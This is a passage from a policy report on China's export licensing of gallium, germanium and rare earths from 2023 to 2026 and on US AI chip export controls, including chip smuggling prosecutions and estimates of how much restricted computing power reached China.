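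In March 2026 Japan went further and protected Lynas against the kind of price collapse that had bankrupted Molycorp. Under Lynas Rare Earths' *Enhanced JARE Agreement for Japanese Industry* (2026), the Japanese partners must buy 5,000 tonnes a year of the magnet metals neodymium and praseodymium until 2038, at no less than $110 a kilogram. They must also buy half of the company's heavy rare earths. The magnet metals alone will cost them at least $550 million a year, more than twice what Japan put into the company in 2011.

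## China's mineral export licences, 2023–2026

China denied that it had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, but since 2023 it has restricted mineral exports openly, through numbered public notices. In its Export Control Law of 2020, China gave the commerce ministry a licensing system and claimed authority over foreigners who broke the rules. The ministry has used the system against the United States several times, and in November 2025 Washington suspended one of its own export-control rules as part of a truce. This was a clearer gain for China than in 2010, when Japan might have released the Chinese fishing captain it had detained anyway, but the concession was temporary and minerals were only one part of the bargain.

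### From licences to a ban

China began with two minor metals, gallium and germanium. On 3 July 2023, it announced that exporting either would require a licence, according to China Justice Observer's *China Imposes Export Controls on Gallium and Germanium* (2023). The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had recently restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. From 1 August, Chinese exporters had to apply through provincial commerce offices to sell abroad either metal or compounds such as gallium arsenide and germanium dioxide (IEA, *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control*). The state-run China Daily reported that some exporters had licences by September.

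*Artificial Intelligence* puts China's share of primary gallium output at 99 per cent and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration at 9,804, compared with 8,100 for rare earth processing and 5,054 for rare earth mining. Like cobalt, gallium is a by-product, mostly of turning bauxite into aluminium. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* traces the monopoly to a surge in Chinese supply around 2010, which drove most other producers out of business over the next decade. The market was worth less than $200 million a year before the controls, so China could alarm foreign arms makers, who need gallium for radar, while risking little revenue.

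On 2 December 2024 Washington expanded its chip controls and blacklisted 140 Chinese semiconductor firms. China replied the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which prohibited exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle". It also barred exports of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Anyone in any country who passed Chinese supplies of these materials on to an American customer would break Chinese law.

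In January 2025 the ministry moved to control the technology for extracting gallium as well. Refineries use a resin to capture the metal from the liquid left over in bauxite processing. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90 per cent of the world's supply of this resin, and industry sources told CSIS that exports had stopped. By May 2025 China was restricting at least 16 minerals and alloys.

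China extended licensing to seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, during a tariff war. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium to any buyer. It covered metals, alloys, oxides and some finished magnets, including the samarium-cobalt type that neodymium magnets had largely replaced after the cobalt shock. Neodymium magnets needed a licence only if they contained terbium or dysprosium. The rule took effect on the day it was announced, whereas the ministry had given gallium buyers four weeks' notice, which many had used to stock up.

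The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) divides these measures into two waves. It treats the controls of 2023–24 primarily as a response to American restrictions on chips, and those of 2025 primarily as a weapon in the tariff war. The dates support this, although the United States was still tightening its technology controls in 2025.

The last and broadest measures came on 9 October 2025. The table shows where the main controls stood in early December 2026.

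| Announced | Measure | Buyers affected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | All countries | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets | All countries | In force |
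| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for rare earth technology and for some goods made abroad | All countries | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

### The 0.1 per cent rule

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the October measure that most alarmed foreign companies, would require a company outside China to get a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The seven elements on the April list counted towards that threshold.

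A value threshold covers parts more easily than finished equipment. Suppose a German firm makes an electric motor worth $500, and its magnet contains five grams of Chinese dysprosium at $1,000 a kilogram. The dysprosium is worth $5, or 1 per cent of the motor's value, which is above the threshold, so the firm needs Beijing's permission to sell the motor to France. If the firm builds the same motor into a machine worth $100,000, the share falls to 0.005 per cent, which is below the threshold.

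The notice lists only magnets, parts and modules that contain those magnets, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films. But it also includes a form that sellers must pass to their customers, and the form extends the 0.1 per cent test to any independently usable product that contains a listed item. A cautious exporter would have followed the form. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Tough Rocks* that the rule applied to any manufactured good above the threshold. The form gives his reading some basis, and the ministry would have been free to choose between it and the narrower reading based on the list.

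Under the notice, the ministry would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users. It would decide case by case on applications connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include all advanced AI processors, and memory chips with 256 or more layers. It would also review case by case applications connected with the machines and materials used to make these chips, and with research on AI with potential military uses. Beijing would have learned a great deal about the chip industry from these applications, and it could have slowed any of them without announcing a ban.

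The rule on goods made abroad never took effect. It was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the notice on 7 November, according to ChemRadar (2025). Only the part of the notice covering re-exports of Chinese-made items had come into force, and it lasted about four weeks.

### What chip factories need

AI processors are silicon chips, and the restricted metals mostly go into the equipment around them. Gallium nitride makes efficient power-conversion chips, and gallium arsenide makes the lasers that send data through optical cables. Integrated circuits took 73 per cent of the gallium used in the United States, and optoelectronic devices, such as lasers and LEDs, took another 26 per cent, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). Germanium goes into the glass of optical fibre and into infrared lenses. Chipmakers also use it as a gas in certain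 processes (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). A severe shortage of either metal could delay the networks and power supplies of a data centre even if processor factories kept running.

Chip factories need rare earths for their machines. Motors with strong rare-earth magnets move silicon wafers into position, and yttrium oxide protects the inside of the chambers where corrosive gases etch the wafers. Factories also polish wafers with cerium oxide. Cerium cost only $1.71 a kilogram in 2025, according to Shelby Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*. It is on neither the April nor the October list, so China had not yet restricted it when people warned that the controls would cut off polishing materials.

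The greater danger was to the toolmakers. Geopolitechs cites a report that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, was bracing for the October rule and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. A delay in licensing one magnet could hold up a machine that a chip factory had ordered years before. China suspended the rule before it could cause such a delay, so the harm remains only a possibility.

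In 2024 the US Geological Survey modelled how mineral shortages would spread through American industry. It estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion and raise gallium prices by more than 150 per cent, according to *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*. CSIS cites a larger Geological Survey estimate of $8 billion for gallium alone. Even that is less than 0.03 per cent of the American economy, though most of the loss would fall on semiconductor companies.

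The documented harm is to suppliers. In February 2026, Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* reported that companies supplying American chipmakers and aircraft builders were running short of yttrium and scandium, and that two were turning customers away. GMT8 Press' *The Rare Earth Trap* adds that the yttrium shortage had not stopped production of microchips or jet engines. In 2023, the big chipmakers had predicted "no material impact" from the gallium licences. There is still no good evidence that the controls have reduced the output of AI processors, although a chipmaker that was paying more or using up its stockpiles would have little reason to publicise it.

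### Prices and shipments

Gallium's price in Rotterdam rose by 43 per cent within a month of the first announcement. By May 2025 it had reached $687 a kilogram, more than 150 per cent above its level before the controls, which was about the rise that the USGS model had predicted for a full ban. Meanwhile, the price inside China was falling because factories could not export their surplus. CSIS says that gallium cost nearly twice as much outside China by early 2024, but this may overstate the gap. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) gives a Chinese price of $325 in January 2024, and doubling it would put the foreign price at $650, almost as high as the May 2025 record.

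Germanium became scarcer than gallium. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18,787 in the same months of 2024 and 7,520 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 79 per cent in two years. The average European price rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, according to Tolcin's figures.

Yttrium had the most severe shortage. China sent the United States 333 tonnes in the eight months before the April controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Aircraft engine makers, which use yttrium to coat hot parts, began rationing it. Outside China, yttrium oxide cost nearly $1,100 a kilogram by May 2026, about 140 times its price before the controls, according to trade-press data in The Oregon Group's *Rare Earth prices surge as China keeps export restrictions*. Dysprosium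 and terbium prices rose four- to fivefold. USGS (2026) records a rise of only 42 per cent in yttrium oxide's average price in 2025, probably because its series follows prices in China.

The Oregon Group also reports that Chinese shipments of these three metals were still down by about half. If supply outside China had fallen by half, the price formula would imply an elasticity of about 0.14 for yttrium and 0.43 to 0.5 for the other two. These figures are rough, because buyers also had stocks and each metal's shipments fell by a different amount, but they fit what users could do at short notice. Magnet makers already knew how to use less dysprosium, but engine makers had no quick replacement for a certified coating.

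Total tonnages do not show these shortages. American imports of rare earth compounds and metals rose by 169 per cent by weight in 2025, according to Johnston, but their total value fell slightly, from $168 million to $165 million. Their average value therefore fell from about $20 a kilogram in 2024 to $7 in 2025. Companies were buying far more of the cheap elements while they struggled to find the expensive ones.

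The controls disrupted carmakers first, within weeks of the April announcement. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki briefly suspended production of its Swift. RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, found that the controls only slightly reduced China's magnet exports over the whole year, and that the main problem for British companies was delay. Exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell more, especially to Japan and the United States. China continued to sell finished magnets, on which its factories earn more, while restricting the materials that foreign magnet makers need.

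### Through Thailand and Mexico

The ban on sales to the United States was easier to evade than the price rises suggest. Soon after it began, large shipments of antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition, started to arrive from Thailand and Mexico, both unusual sources. Reuters found the shipments in customs and shipping records and reported that at least one Chinese-owned company was involved, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg as *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). Visit in Rajasthan's *Bypassing China's critical minerals export ban* repeats the Reuters count of more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides between December 2024 and April 2025, which exceeded the total for the previous three years.

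Neither country could easily have produced so much. Each has a single antimony smelter and mines little of the metal, and Mexico's smelter reopened only in April 2025, according to another version of the story in The Sun Malaysia. So most of the antimony was probably Chinese. Shipping data cannot prove this for any one cargo, and the head of a firm that vets shipments told Reuters that the records did not identify the companies responsible.

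Chinese gallium evidently still reached the United States too. Although the ban covered most of 2025, American imports of gallium metal rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to 25,000 in 2025, more than the 19,000 that American factories used. Importers paid an average of $580 a kilogram, about 30 per cent more than the year before. Some of this metal may have come from recycling or old stocks abroad. But producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of new gallium that year, so much of the rest must have originally come from China, whether it left before or after the ban began.

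American imports of germanium metal fell by 67 per cent in 2025, to 7,000 kilograms, although Reuters had expected in July that imports of all three banned metals would match or exceed their earlier levels. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, mostly because buyers wanted Canadian material before possible new tariffs, but combined imports of the metal and dioxide still fell by a quarter. Diversion works best when China keeps selling plenty of a metal to other countries, and China had cut its germanium sales to them as well.

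In a note to Wang and colleagues' article on the 2010 dispute, published just after the ban, an editor predicted that American firms could divert trade as well as the Chinese chip designer Huawei and chip manufacturer SMIC had done. The prediction was largely right about gallium and antimony. China took this diversion seriously enough to bring together more than ten ministries in May 2025, including the one responsible for state security, for a campaign against mineral smuggling.

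### Licences and the oil embargo

In 1973 Arab producers embargoed oil sales to countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, compares that embargo with China's licences and finds two main differences. The first is that China and the United States depend on each other's factories and customers, while the US and Soviet economies were largely separate in 1973. The second is that China controls the refining of metals that trade in small quantities, rather than a raw material that trades on large, open markets, as oil did. Camba concludes that licensing lets Beijing restrict supply without declaring an embargo, which leaves it room to deny the restriction.

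The comparison helps explain why an exporter would prefer licences. The Arab producers named their targets but could not control where their oil went once they had sold it. Oil companies rearranged their deliveries, and the shortage spread to friendly and unfriendly countries alike. Chinese officials, by contrast, ask who the final customer is before the metal leaves port.

Chinese officials have used export licences to favour some buyers over others. After China eased its restrictions in November 2025, its magnet shipments to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 per cent lower. During a dispute over Taiwan in early 2026, China tightened controls on exports to Japan. Its commerce ministry put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods, according to an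 article listed in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Yttrium Exports Remained Depressed in Q2 2026* (2026) found that the European Union and South Korea were receiving the steadiest supplies of yttrium. European companies had less reason to support Washington in its dispute with China because it was harming them less.

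Applicants also have to reveal what they need, and the ministry asks gallium importers for details of every end user. This gives it something close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. A Japanese or German firm that resells gallium to Americans risks losing its only large source if the ministry finds out, and the American market is small enough that some firms may stop selling there. USGS noted that foreign companies found it hard to rebuild their stocks because each export had to have a committed use. The licence weakened one of the buyer's best defences against the next restriction.

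A stockpile of refined metal relieves a bottleneck in processing until it runs out, so Camba goes too far in arguing that stockpiles cannot. Rare earth stockpiles would also have been very cheap to buy before the controls began. In the eight months before April 2025, the United States imported Chinese yttrium at a rate of about 500 tonnes a year. A year's supply would have cost about $4 million at the old price of roughly $8 a kilogram. At the May 2026 price, the same quantity would have cost about $550 million, if that much was available.

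This flexibility also has drawbacks for China. Its gallium producers had unsold metal at home while foreign buyers offered record prices, and months of waiting gave even favoured customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Ball expected Beijing to vary its enforcement so that foreign companies would never feel enough pressure to invest in alternatives. If that was the plan, it failed in 2025, because the April controls alarmed carmakers and governments on three continents.

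### What Washington gave

Shortages of magnets led the United States to negotiate in the spring of 2025, and the two governments agreed on a 90-day truce. China announced the October rules shortly before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea. At the end of October the two leaders agreed on a one-year pause. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In return, as Camba notes, the US Commerce Department paused a new rule that extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm.

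In the same bargain, Washington also halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China promised to buy American soybeans and dropped some of its own tariffs. The mineral controls cannot explain all of these concessions, because the tariffs were also hurting both countries.

China's mineral export licences are a good explanation for the pause in the Commerce Department's rule. The rule appeared on 29 September, China issued a notice with a similar clause on half-owned subsidiaries ten days later, and the two were suspended together. CSIS argues more broadly that rare earths have repeatedly restrained American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. CSIS wants more public investment in mining, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the sequence of events in 2025 supports its view.

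But Washington gave up fairly little. The rule it gave up was only six weeks old, and the older American controls on advanced chips stayed in place. China's first controls had achieved even less. Its gallium and germanium licences of 2023 did not stop Washington from expanding the chip controls in December 2024. Rare earths probably gave China more leverage because a shortage of cheap magnets can idle a car factory and its workers.

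China also kept more than Washington seems to have expected. The rules it traded away had mostly not taken effect, and it kept the April controls, which were causing the shortages. After the meeting Trump declared that "all of the rare earth has been settled". According to USGS, the American government said that China would issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, and that these would effectively eliminate the April controls. China issued some to selected exporters but never withdrew the controls. They remain in force a year later (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), and RUSI expects them to stay.

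The pause was due to end in November 2026. According to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), the two governments formalised an extension of the wider truce on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China will keep the October rules suspended until 10 January 2027 while the two sides negotiate a longer trade deal. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists 11 January as the new start date for the rule on goods made abroad.

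Trump and Xi met again later in November. On the 24th the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. The extension is for only two months, although The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes it as "through 2027". Extensions this short let China make the same concession several times during one negotiation. The ban on sales to American military users never lapsed.

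### Refining outside China

American spending on rare earths since April 2025 has been far larger than Japan's after 2010. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in commitments from five departments and agencies. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and became its largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, with the government paying the difference if the market price is lower. At the 2025 average price of $69, the government would pay $41 a kilogram, or $41 million for every thousand tonnes. If the market price is higher than $110, the company and the government share the extra income. The guarantee attracted private money, including $1 billion from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs.

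Output outside China has begun to rise in response to the controls. Johnston estimates that the United States produced 800 tonnes of refined rare earth compounds and metals in 2023, 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025. The 2025 figure equals a third of the 27,000 tonnes the country used that year. Most of this output is light rare earths, but the April controls apply to heavier, scarcer ones. Lynas already separates some of these in Malaysia. MP Materials is adding heavy rare earth separation with a $150 million government loan, and Australia has lent Iluka Resources $1.25 billion for a refinery.

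Ball thinks these efforts will work faster than most experts expect, and he compares them to the rapid growth of mask production in 2020. But separating rare earths is much harder than making masks. MP Materials relied on help from a Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, when it developed Mountain Pass in 2017, and one of the suspended October rules restricts this kind of know-how, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. An analyst quoted by S&P Global in January 2026 expected shortages of yttrium, lutetium, terbium and dysprosium to continue through 2027 while new plants start up.

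Gallium should be easier, because so little of it is needed. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China could produce about 120 tonnes a year, six times what American factories report using, but almost all of that capacity is idle. The idle plants closed because Chinese gallium was cheaper, and their owners would need a guaranteed price and a substitute for Sunresin's resin before reopening them. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In November 2025 the American government gave $29.9 million to a company that plans to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste in Louisiana.

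American arms makers have the least time to replace Chinese rare earth magnets, because Pentagon purchasing rules forbid them to use the magnets from 1 January 2027. In the spring of 2026, CSIS doubted that every company could find another supplier by then.

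## US export controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of the best processors for training and running AI models and of the machines for making them. China's later licensing of mineral exports did not get these controls lifted. The controls are a form of withholding, but Washington has not offered to lift them in return for any particular concession. They are meant to keep China's AI industry behind America's, so they have to work for years. By December 2026 China was still far behind in computing power, but its companies had obtained a great deal of it by smuggling, renting and stockpiling, and Washington had repeatedly changed which chips it allowed China to buy.

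### Four chokepoints, mostly outside the United States

An AI processor depends on four stages that a few companies dominate.

| Stage | Main companies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung a distant second | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

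Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make most of them. Its position also depends on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon, and only ASML makes the ones that use extreme ultraviolet light, which factories need to print the smallest features economically.

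Of the four, only design is mainly American. Camba (2026) estimates in *The Burn and the Choke* that American and allied firms supply roughly 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, but those firms are regulated by several governments with interests of their own. ASML and its Japanese competitors could have replaced American toolmakers in China if the Netherlands and Japan had not adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

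Washington also applies its controls abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Because advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, TSMC needs American permission to send a controlled AI chip from Taiwan to China. This arrangement is close to the hub that Farrell and Newman described, and China's suspended 0.1 per cent rule for rare earths resembles the American rule. But the American rule does not let US officials search a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia, so they still need the local police.

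### Limits that designers could work around

The Commerce Department's first general limits, of October 2022, rested on a performance score. To compute it, multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

A100 (2020): 312 × 16 ≈ 5,000

H100 (2022): 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connection but not the processor, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen, a chip policy analyst, told Congress that China bought an enormous number of them in the year they were legal. Nvidia's total sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion.

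In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a total processing performance score of only about 2,400 but very fast memory, so it runs trained models much better than one would expect from that score. In December 2024 Washington added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

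Chinese companies had time to buy chips between rounds of controls. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch estimates that these H20s could perform as many 8-bit operations per second as about 220,000 H100s, so the companies paid roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Servers with smuggled chips cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, judging by Epoch's figures for the largest criminal case. Even if smugglers doubled that price, their customers got far more raw computing per dollar than H20 buyers did, although this comparison ignores the H20's fast memory.

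### Reversals, 2025–2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had gone further than Biden in one respect by requiring a licence for the H20, but it lifted that restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

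| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above a performance limit and for advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Limits widened to cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule published; dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20; lifted in July |
| Late 2025 | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, for a fee |
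| May 2026 | Confirmation that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for five more countries |

The decision to allow sales of the H200, within eight months of restricting the H20, was Washington's largest retreat. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the original limit and almost seven times the H20's. The American government takes 25 per cent of the price, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), an NBC News story. For this generation of chips, Washington had moved from withholding towards the older practice of selling at a higher price.

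Criminal enforcement looked inconsistent with export policy in December 2025. CyberScoop pointed out that prosecutors announced a guilty plea for smuggling H100 and H200 chips while the administration was preparing to let China buy H200s. Commerce investigators described the smuggled chips as among the most sensitive technologies under American export law.

Officials have also disagreed about what their own rules covered. On 31 May 2026 Commerce confirmed that any company with a parent headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without a licence, and that Trump officials disputed whether this gap ever existed. Allen had told Congress that Chinese subsidiaries abroad could not legally buy the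 H100, which supports the Trump officials' reading. Even so, a rule restricts exports less than its text implies when lawyers and officials read it differently.

### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Unlike chromium, AI chips can be used remotely, so a programmer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly leased chips in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. This was generally legal if neither the customer nor the purpose was restricted. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity available to China by remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, renting had become a larger source of computing power for China than smuggling.

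Commerce responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Commerce decides on licence applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social media companies use.

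According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined score above 12 million, the total for about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is far below what a leading Chinese laboratory would want to rent. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading one large order across them. A centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop.

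The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to import chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Foreign governments may suspect that the rule protects American cloud companies as well as national security.

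Commerce threatens "countries that tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, a lower status under its export rules and other penalties. It is thus coercing third countries, some of them close partners, to maintain a chokepoint against China. Commerce also requires data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers, which gives Washington more information, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

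The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the consensus between the two governments. Beijing nevertheless extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban a week later.

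It is too early to know how much the rule will reduce Chinese computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business was delayed or cancelled in the rule's first weeks. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them on chips abroad. If so, the rule would push training, their most demanding work, onto Chinese processors.

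### Smuggling: what prosecutors have proved

The physical evasion of the controls is much better documented than most diversion of minerals, but the largest figures are still allegations.

| Case | Quantity or value | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Company and owner have pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought through an intermediary; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
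| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers allegedly sent to China | Nine people indicted |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for in press reports | Criminal investigation; no charges announced |

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million from China. Based on the plea, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At about $30,000 each, those chips would have cost about $53 million, so perhaps a third of the $160 million worth reached China. The department also charged two other men in the same operation, but those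 charges were unproven when it announced them.

The biggest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

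One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third man is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that a large scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

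EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 compliance check that counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already gone. As with relabelled Rhodesian chromium, the inspectors relied on evidence from people with an interest in deceiving them.

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 processors, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia could find the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, or they could be in storage or in places Nvidia did not check.

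In November 2026 the Departments of Justice and Commerce commented, unusually, on the open investigation into Megaspeed (Department of Justice, 2026). *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises their statement. Commerce opened a case in 2024 and inspected the company with Singaporean officers in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and Commerce has not put it on its main blacklist. The two departments counted six smuggling investigations and 17 defendants under the Trump administration.

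### How many chips got through?

The public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents reaching China by the end of 2025. Nearly nine-tenths of this total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, that no court has fully examined. If only the $510 million of Super Micro servers named in the indictment reached China, the Super Micro figure falls from 141,000 to roughly 29,000.

Epoch AI tries to correct for both false allegations and undetected smuggling. One of its models starts from diversion cases, discounts those that may be false, and assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, although the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The other multiplies the number of sellers inside China by their likely sales. The models give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000 through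 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two models agree, which is reassuring but not decisive, because parts of both draw on the same newspaper investigations. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that sellers had sold about $1 billion of restricted chips in China in three months, including Nvidia's B200, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Nvidia replied that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia knew of the sales, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

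Customs records offer a more independent check. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials, but an importer has less reason to lie to Chinese officials because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips. Some of the $3.2 billion gap could instead come from differences in how the two countries classify goods.

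Smaller cases suggest that the trade had become ordinary. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found government records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of a server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. This is above Epoch's median estimate but within its range, and SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year after the end of the period Epoch covers.

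At Epoch's median estimate of 660,000, smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, but only about 3 per cent of the world's. China therefore held roughly 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power, including the smuggled chips.

### What China has built instead

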